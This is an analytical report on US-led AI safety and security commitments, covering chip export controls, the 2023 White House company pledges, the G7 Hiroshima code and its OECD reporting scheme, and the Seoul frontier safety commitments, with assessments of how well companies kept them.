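# US-led international commitments on AI safety and security, and how well they last when computing power is contested

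## What the United States asked others to promise, and why chips give it leverage

Since 2023 the United States has backed several international arrangements on artificial intelligence (AI), most of which are not legally binding. AI companies have promised governments that they will test their models before release. Governments have signed joint declarations about the risks of AI, and several have set up public institutes to test advanced models and linked those institutes in a network. Since December 2025 the United States has also led a coalition on AI supply chains, and it has held talks with China. The earlier arrangements dealt mostly with AI safety, which means preventing harm from AI systems through accident or misuse. The later ones focus more on AI security, which means protecting models, chips and states from theft, attack and hostile use.

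Over the same period, the US government has used licences to decide which foreign buyers can get the most advanced AI chips. Those chips supply most of the world's compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. A government that signs a declaration with the United States may therefore also be waiting for US permission to import chips.

### Five kinds of commitment

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) lists the instruments that governments had produced by early 2025, including ethical principles, voluntary codes of conduct, the network of safety institutes, and one binding convention between states, from the Council of Europe. The differences that matter most for how long these instruments last are whom they bind and what happens to a party that breaks them.

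| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that ratify it, under international law | Other parties can demand compliance, suspend their own obligations after a serious breach, or use any dispute procedure in the text |
| Political declaration | Nobody in law; governments give their word | Criticism, and less trust in the next negotiation |
| Voluntary company pledge | Nobody as such; the company gives its word | Bad publicity. A regulator may act against a public statement that deceives customers, which is a different thing from enforcing the promise |
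| Technical cooperation project | The agencies taking part, usually for as long as they want to and have the budget | The work stops |
| Export control | Anyone who handles the controlled item, including foreigners who never agreed to anything | Penalties, refused licences, a place on a trade blacklist |

Export controls differ from the other arrangements because one government imposes them and nobody promises anything. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides the authority, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules.

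Export controls are legally binding, but they can change from one year to the next, as the Affiliates Rule shows. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. In November 2025 it suspended the rule for a year, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The extension notice, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), cites the provision of the 2018 act that lets the bureau make such changes without prior notice or public comment.

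### How a chip gets made

An AI chip crosses several borders before anyone trains a model on it. US companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most AI chips. Factories print the designs onto silicon with lithography machines, which project circuit patterns with light. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the dominant maker of these machines. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces the wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits, and does the advanced packaging, which mounts processor and memory together as one unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the three critical inputs; South Korean firms are the leading makers of the memory. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a single foundry in Taiwan makes the chips behind almost all the computing power used for notable AI models.

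The finished chips go mostly to cloud providers, which install them in data centres and rent out access to them. Even OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* shows.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and distinguishes where a supplier is headquartered from where production happens. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, while activity in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov point out that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself. This makes the American position puzzling at first, since the most important factory is in Taiwan, off the coast of China.

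### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule places some goods under US export law even when foreigners make them abroad and sell them to other foreigners. *Out of Control*, a legal comment critical of the rule, traces it to 1959, when it covered military products. The first Trump administration widened it in 2020, most prominently against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and the Biden administration applied it to advanced computing chips in October 2022.

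The provision on advanced computing, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, sets two conditions. (The text described here is that of November 2024; BIS amended the surrounding regulations in November 2026.)

Under the first condition, the product must be an advanced chip, a computer built on one, or a related item on the control list. It must also be the direct product of listed US technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product. A plant qualifies if even one piece of its essential equipment, including testing equipment, is a direct product of that technology or software.

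The second condition is that the seller knows the item is going to a country in certain groups, or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If both conditions hold, the item falls under US export rules, and other provisions determine whether the sale needs a licence.

The rule can apply to a chip that never enters the United States. For example, it covers a chip designed with American software, made by TSMC partly with American tools, and offered by a dealer to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm. Almost all advanced factories use American equipment, so in practice the rule covers such chips almost wherever they are made, except for those China can make by itself.

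BIS enforces this abroad. *Out of Control* describes the case of Seagate, a disk-drive maker incorporated in Ireland, which used machines in Singapore to coat drives that it sold to Huawei. The drives were ordinary goods, but the rule applied because the machines derived from controlled US technology and Huawei was on the blacklist. The paper argues that this blacklist version of the rule probably violates international law, or soon will, because it covers goods with no security significance and because Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a bargain with China. The objection is much weaker against the chip provision. The paper accepts that international law would likely defer to rules that single out specific sensitive items.

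Foreign governments have no effective court in which to challenge any of this, but they can retaliate or buy less American technology. Smugglers can also get around the restrictions. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate under which smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025.

### What makes compute contested

On 27 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, put the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%.

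Those figures measure where chips are located, but ownership follows a similar pattern. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

US allies are not much better placed than rivals, and some are worse. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to hold less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips.

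Here, compute is contested when several governments want the same chips, data centres or models and one of them can decide who goes without. This can happen between friends as easily as between enemies. How much leverage the deciding government gains depends on what the others could get if they walked away. They currently have few alternatives for hardware, as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But the United States itself depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, so it cannot treat every partner as merely a customer.

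### Three things a government can withhold

Chips are the obvious source of leverage. The United States can stop future shipments by refusing export licences, but this does little about chips that have already arrived, which keep working.

The second is remote use of a data centre. A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia without importing anything. According to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), cloud providers worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export. In December 2025 the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) announced a bill to change this and said that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access. The House passed its version in January 2026, and the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

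Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that rents significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts US-headquartered companies there if they meet reporting requirements. It applies without those countries' agreement, and BIS warns that any country that tolerates evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US control system.

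The third source of leverage is access to finished models. Most foreign users of frontier models (those at or near the most capable level of their time) never handle the chips or the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They send requests to a company's servers and get answers back. This access can end within hours, as foreign users of two American models found in June 2026, so it is the quickest of the three to withdraw. A government that has copied the weights of an openly published model can't be cut off this way, but it still needs chips to run the model.

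### Why safety promises and chip supplies become linked

Chip exports are tied to security commitments partly for a practical reason. A country that hosts advanced chips may also host the weights of the models that run on them, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The supplier therefore has good reason to ask for guards, customer checks and a ban on resale before it ships the chips. The November 2026 rule requires data centres, foreign foundries and exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers. Those who refuse these commitments do not get the chips.

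Chips also give the United States leverage in bargaining. Most governments that sign AI safety declarations have no frontier developer at home, so signing demands little of them, but they highly value a reliable supply of chips. Washington can offer chips in exchange for a signature, or for something unrelated to safety, such as investment. A signature is therefore weak evidence of conviction when the signatory also wants an export licence. A partner that cannot get chips, in turn, may conclude that talk of risk is a pretext for keeping it behind.

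Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy go further and argue that the countries hosting the data centres will decide who controls AI and what values it contains. They urge democracies to build faster, and their claim looks too strong given Liu and Turobov's finding that location alone does not give control. The United States has much more to bargain with than a country that only hosts data centres, because it also has the owners and the legal reach.

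In February 2025, Kerry and colleagues expected countries to group according to their security interests, with the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and only narrow agreement between the United States and China. It was still reasonable then to treat the allies as a single group.

### From Biden to Trump

The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes two tracks in US policy, one to protect technology and one to promote it among partners, and both go back to 2018. The Biden administration emphasized protection, with chip controls in 2022 and a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, while also sponsoring safety pledges and testing institutes. The second Trump administration dropped that scheme, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and focused on selling American AI to partners who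 offer something in return. The change is one of emphasis, since the November 2026 rule is as protective as much of what came before it.

The eight cases run across both administrations:

- July 2023: the first White House commitments by AI companies
- October 2023 and May 2024: the G7 code of conduct and the Seoul company commitments
- November 2023 to February 2026: declarations between governments, from Bletchley to New Delhi
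- From May 2024: talks on AI between the United States and China
- November 2024: the launch of the network of government testing institutes
- January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule, and later the chip deals that replaced it
- December 2025: Pax Silica, the supply-chain coalition
- June 2026: the order that cut off foreign users of two AI models

The Diffusion Rule and the June 2026 order are US legal measures rather than promises. They belong with the promises because they show how Washington used its leverage while those promises were in place.

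### Four tests of durability

An arrangement is durable if it keeps its members, activity and content after a change of government or a conflict of interest. Four tests make this definition specific enough to apply.

The first test is whether a commitment survives a change of government. For most of the cases, that change came in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office. Anything begun later, including Pax Silica, has not yet faced this test.

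The second is continued activity. Members should still be meeting, publishing, testing models or spending money on the work. A declaration fails if it remains on a government website but nothing is happening under it.

The third criterion is unchanged content, because an arrangement can keep its members and meetings while its purpose gradually changes. The check is to compare the current text and work programme with the originals, identify which obligations have gone, and find out whether the members said so openly.

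The last test is whether a party kept its word when doing so meant losing a sale, a technical lead or a negotiating advantage. This test deserves the most weight because an arrangement that requires very little can easily pass the other three. It is also the hardest to apply, because real conflicts between a promise and a party's interests are rare, parties seldom give their reasons, and a company or government that behaved well may have had nothing to gain by behaving badly.

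## The 2023 White House commitments by AI companies

The earliest of the eight cases began as a domestic arrangement. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and urged them to build safeguards into their products. On 21 July those four companies, joined by Amazon, Inflection and Meta, made eight public promises at the White House. No law required them to sign. But *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet the White House issued that day, announced that the administration was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation.

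Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as a "bridge to government action", and the executive order followed on 30 October. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, as it prepared to release Apple Intelligence. Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024) mentioned experts' doubts that the pledges could be enforced.

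Nvidia signed as a model developer. The pledges don't mention chips or who may buy them, although the United States had been restricting chip sales to China since October 2022. The safety promises and the chip controls were largely separate at this stage.

### The eight promises

The original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits each company to:

1. test its models by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make them do harmful things, using both staff and outside experts
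2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks
6. publish what its models can and cannot do, and which uses suit them
7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
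8. build AI that helps with major problems such as cancer and climate change

Some of the commitments are fairly detailed. The testing promise lists the risks to look for, including help with biological weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment and a model's ability to copy itself. But *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, pointed out that the text does not explicitly specify how test results should affect release decisions. A company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test.

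The promise to protect model weights applies only to weights that a company has not released, so Meta could keep publishing the weights of its Llama models without breaking it.

Where the promises refer to particular models, the July text covers only those more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, and it lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the frontier models. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares a new model with the best one the same company has produced. If Cohere had then built a model better than any of its earlier ones but weaker than GPT-4, only the September text would have covered it.

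The September definition is nearly always the wider of the two. The exception is when a company keeps a stronger model in-house. It could then release a weaker one that still outperforms every model on the market, and argue that the pledges do not apply.

The September text covered a wider range of models but softened some of the demands. Testing now had to be consistent with privacy law and the company's contracts, and the listed risks applied only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A new passage said that companies' responsibilities differ depending on their role. Both versions state that the companies intend the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force.

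### A starting point for talks abroad

The administration considered foreign governments from the outset. By July it had consulted 20 of them about the pledges, including close allies such as Britain and Japan as well as India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. Consultation gave these governments no role in checking what the companies did.

A week after the July ceremony, Secretary of State Blinken and Commerce Secretary Raimondo called the pledges "a starting point" in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*. They said the United States would work through the G7 to "expand and internationalise" them. Japan was then leading G7 talks on AI, known as the Hiroshima Process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023.

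The State Department's *U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance and Trust* (2024), part of its digital policy strategy, credits the United States with having "internationalized and expanded on" the pledges through that process. This is the US government's own account of talks that another country led. Still, the order of events makes some American influence likely. The United States had no general AI law to use as a model, so it offered its companies' pledges instead.

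### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

On the first anniversary of the commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done to meet them, and six replied. In August 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on how well they had kept the commitments.

A promise to "protect children" has no clear test for success, so the researchers first had to make the pledges measurable. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the White House text, and wrote a criterion for passing each one. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it met the criterion. Its overall score is the share of the 30 points it earned.

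The researchers counted only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. They read technical reports, safety policies and blog posts, then ran a standard query for each company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, to find documents they had missed. For indicators about a specific model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

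Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That rate is respectable but not very high, since about half of the final scores were passes and random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to vague pledges and uncertainty about how they applied to each company.

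### One indicator, from pledge to score

In the White House text, for example, the commitment on model weights includes "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". Wang and colleagues turned this into a two-part criterion. The company must limit access to people who need it for their role, and the restriction must apply to the weights themselves, not just to data or code.

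OpenAI passed because it had described an internal service that manages access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic failed because its published policy discussed access management but did not specifically connect it to weights. Cohere had written that only employees who need access for their role can reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. Cohere also failed, on the grounds that securing cloud infrastructure is not the same as securing weights.

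Google's pass is hard to reconcile with Cohere's failure. The stated reason is that Google gives access only to staff who need it for business purposes, and the source is a general document on how the company protects its production services. That document may contain more detail, but judging by the short justification alone, Google seems to have been held to a lower standard than Cohere. A single indicator changes a company's overall score by only 3.3 percentage points, but it matters much more within the commitment on weights, which has three indicators.

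### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments varied about as widely:

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
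|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such content and mostly passed by default; the other eight averaged 84% |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but only five published evaluations of severe risks |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority |
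| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 belonged to a US AI Safety Institute consortium; only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave the government non-public information |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed tests for every listed type of risk |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed a sustained effort to explain AI to citizens |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
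| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The last row needs a correction. Wang and colleagues give 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results, and Palantir accounts for the difference. In their detailed table, they give Palantir full marks for weight protection by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. Counting Palantir as zero makes the average 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero. Keeping the default marks raises the average to 23%, with ten companies scoring zero, which still leaves weight protection in last place.

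The commitment to protect model weights matters most when compute is scarce. A government that cannot buy enough chips to train a frontier model has a strong reason to steal one, since it would not have to train a stolen copy. Anthropic was the only company that had publicly indicated that it had a programme to detect insider threats to its models.

The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself earned a company up to two of the 30 points, which explains only a small part of the gap.

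### How much the scores prove

A low score may only mean that a company disclosed little, because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish what they did. Salesforce, for example, had announced 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no credit for them because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. The 53% is best read as the share of the promises for which an outsider could find evidence.

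The score also doesn't set a lower limit on how much the companies did, because they got some points by default and the scoring was sometimes generous. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

Companies are also justified in keeping some information private, especially about model weights, because a detailed description of their defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more. Their argument is convincing for basic facts, since confirming that an insider-threat programme exists reveals very little. Ten or eleven companies had not shown even one of the three protections.

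A high score does not show that the pledges changed anything, because the study has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison with companies that never signed. Within days of the first signing, the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) that many AI companies were already red-teaming their models. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a similar point about outside testing and published research on risks.

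Some of the evidence in the study describes work that predates the pledges, so the pledges did not cause it. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a 2019 source, and Meta's points for climate work and AI education rest on 2022 sources.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledges mainly showed which companies were already careful. Signing may still have made it harder for those companies to stop being careful, but this study can't show that.

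### Promises that nobody checked

The White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies or report their actions to the public. Some companies made their own claims about what they had done. Meta, for instance, said it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues rejected this claim because they required companies to share more than what was already public. They were more positive about an Anthropic web page that lists each of the company's commitments beside the steps it has taken, but they did not treat the page as proof that Anthropic had complied.

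They make three recommendations for future pledges:

- **Precise wording.** A commitment should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- **Clear targets.** Companies that train models, supply chips or sell software built on other firms' models should not all sign the same list. A promise to guard weights means little from a company that has none.
- **Public verification.** Companies should report on each commitment, for example six months after signing, and make clear what they changed because of it.

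The third would help the most, because without it the other two only make a broken promise easier to describe. But a public report is a poor way to verify security measures that a company has good reason to keep secret, and the paper does not resolve this problem. A government or an independent auditor would need confidential access to verify them.

### After the executive order was revoked

*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records that President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. The Biden administration had said that the order "built on" the companies' pledges (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). But the two were separate, since the order gave instructions to federal agencies and the companies had made the pledges themselves. Wang and colleagues note that the revocation did not undo the pledges.

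It is harder to say what remained in practice. The pledges had no joint office, budget or reporting schedule, so there was little activity for a new president to end. International summits at least gave companies an occasion to report. Before the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) said the company remained committed to the promises made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. That leaves unclear whether OpenAI still considered itself bound by its pledges to the Biden White House.

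The companies could also argue that some of the pledges have expired, since they were meant to last only until regulation covering "substantially the same issues" replaced them. OpenAI has a governance framework that describes how it reduces risks as defined in California's AI law, and CIO Dive reports that the EU's AI Act goes fully into effect in August 2027. The pledges do not specify whether a state or foreign law is enough, or who judges whether the issues are substantially the same, so each company can decide for itself.

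More specific agreements now cover part of the promise to share information with governments. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models, so they alone earned the point for giving the government non-public information. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since made similar agreements with CAISI, the renamed institute, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, which also covers the June 2026 order on voluntary early access to new models. xAI had never signed the White House pledges. The testing agreements are also voluntary, but each is with a government agency that will notice if a company stops sending its models.

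## The G7 code of conduct and the Seoul company commitments

Two documents extended companies' 2023 White House promises to other countries. The G7, which brings together seven large democracies and the European Union, published a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed a set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. The code covers more ground than the Seoul commitments, but an outsider could catch a company breaking little of it. The Seoul signatories promised to hold back a model whose risks they cannot control, which could mean giving up a product.

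### The Hiroshima code

The G7 announced its code on the same day that President Biden issued his executive order on AI, as VentureBeat reported in *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*. Much of it resembled the White House pledges. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions for developers, including testing for the dangers that the White House had listed, protecting model weights, guarding against insider threats and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

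The G7 added that the reports developers publish on significant new releases should cover their evaluations of risks to human rights. Developers should also share information about incidents, help write international technical standards, and protect personal data and copyright. The G7's list of risks is longer and includes a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

The G7 code is not binding. The governments call it "voluntary guidance", and it names no signatories. It states that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", which reads like a prohibition. But the G7 did not define a substantial risk or name anyone to judge it, so an outsider could show that a company had broken the rule only if the company had behaved very badly.

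Unlike the White House, the G7 governments promised a way to monitor whether organisations were following the code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, they gave that job to the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries.

### What the OECD reports allow a reader to check

The reporting scheme opened on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Participating organisations answer a questionnaire built around the code's 11 actions, covering topics such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. They must attest that their answers are accurate and report again at least every 12 months. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

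Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm only three things before publishing a report: that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation whose conduct turns out not to match its report, but the rules do not assign anyone to look for mismatches.

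Readers can therefore find out what a company claims to do and hold the company to it later. Since October 2026, they have also been able to compare two reports from Anthropic, Microsoft or OpenAI and see what has changed. They still have to take the company's word for whether a particular test took place and how a model performed in it, unless the company chooses to supply evidence.

Comparing companies is harder still. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* acknowledges that the reports are not always comparable, partly because a broad definition of advanced AI let very different organisations take part. Participants also strongly object to any ranking because it could penalise honesty and discourage others from joining. Their concern is reasonable because companies can leave a voluntary scheme, but those with the least to show would benefit most from having no rankings.

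The OECD lists 25 reports from the first round and 35 from 2026, up to 19 November. At least 15 organisations reported both times. The scheme opened two and a half weeks after President Trump returned to office, and American companies have kept reporting since.

Much of the growth has come from organisations far from the frontier of AI, partly because the OECD opened the second version of the scheme to a wider range of organisations. The 2026 reporters include the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. Ten of the reporters are from France and seven are from the United States.

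Coverage of the leading developers is patchier. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, found that Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had submitted nothing by mid-2026. No Chinese company appears on the OECD's list. Reports are due every year, but as of 19 November 2026 the list included only one from Amazon, submitted in October 2025.

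Several participants told the OECD that reporting had clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. If so, they have their own reasons to keep reporting, which helps the scheme last but also makes a report weak evidence that a company has given anything up.

### Who was behind the Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments convened the Seoul summit, secured the company commitments and announced them, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. The United States took part and backed the summit's intergovernmental declaration but did not run the process. Its influence came mainly through its companies and through text that its officials had already negotiated with them.

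Nine of the 16 original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The American companies Magic and Nvidia and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, bringing the total to 20, with 11 from the United States and three from China.

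The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, draw directly on the White House pledges. The second paragraph lists "current best practices" that the companies agree to follow, and all eight of those pledges are on the list.

The rest of the text deals with the gap between a bad test result and the decision to release a model, which GovAI had pointed out in the White House version.

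### From a threshold to a decision

Each company undertook to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance which risks it would not accept and what it would do about them. The deadline was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to cover a sequence of steps:

1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
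2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It explains how it chose them and gives specific examples.
3. It describes the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds, including changes to the model's behaviour and better security for its weights.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the risk left after safeguards is below the threshold.
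5. If no safeguards can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

In practice, a threshold usually triggers extra protection rather than a ban. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Before launching the model in May 2025, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a dangerous capability threshold in its policy. The company strengthened the security of the weights, made the model harder to trick into giving forbidden answers, and launched it.

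The weak point of this sequence is that the company makes nearly every judgement itself. It chooses the thresholds, tests the model and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Governments give input on the thresholds "as appropriate". The company must explain "how, if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing its models, so a company that involves none can comply by saying so.

In a passage that became more important later, the signatories noted that their approaches to meeting the commitments "may evolve", and promised to explain any changes publicly. A company that later weakens its framework can cite this passage to defend itself. Its critics can answer that the passage lets a company change its method but not drop the final step. Theirs is the more natural reading, but the text names nobody to settle the question.

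### How many companies published a framework

On 19 February 2025, shortly after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise. As of June 2026, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Mistral had not.

Zhang and colleagues put the total at 12 published frameworks as of December 2025. Eight of the 20 signatories had therefore missed the commitment, including all three from China. An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, kept by a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the same totals and names the companies:

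| Home country | Framework published | No full framework |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| France | | Mistral |
| China | | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |

Two of the eight had published something, but METR did not count either document as a full framework. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

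More recent figures cover only some of the signatories. The Future of Life Institute examined nine leading developers, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven had signed in Seoul, and five of those had frameworks. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none more than 15 months after the deadline.

Nine of the 11 American signatories complied, according to METR's list, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. The American companies were more likely to be building models that might reach a threshold, and some had started early. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. The commitments also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company further behind may have seen little purpose in a framework. It still had to publish one, because the commitments made no exception for companies that were behind.

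A published framework may not commit a company to much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers acknowledge may be natural in such a young field. They found many commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word.

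The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found the same problem at specific companies. They could not identify a procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a release decision. OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group. It was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

Part of the Seoul commitments has become state law. Since 1 January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A large developer covered by these laws can no longer simply abandon its framework, but it still decides what the framework says and can change it.

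### What Chinese companies promised at home

Although there are no Chinese frameworks, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024. A state-backed industry alliance organised the commitments, and the signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek. According to Zhang and colleagues, the companies pledged to assess the safety of models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and set up ways to manage vulnerabilities and other risks.

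An updated version followed in July 2025, and five more companies joined. It called for closer assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. That same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary model framework for companies, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

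The domestic pledges overlap with the Seoul commitments on testing, but the passages that Zhang and colleagues quote contain no equivalent of the Seoul promise to withhold a model above a threshold. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but it has not released the findings.

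Chinese companies also face legal duties that most of their American competitors did not have in 2024. A provider of a public chatbot that could influence public opinion must register it and pass a security assessment before launch. These rules deal mainly with content and information security. They could catch some dangerous models, but they were not designed for catastrophic risks.

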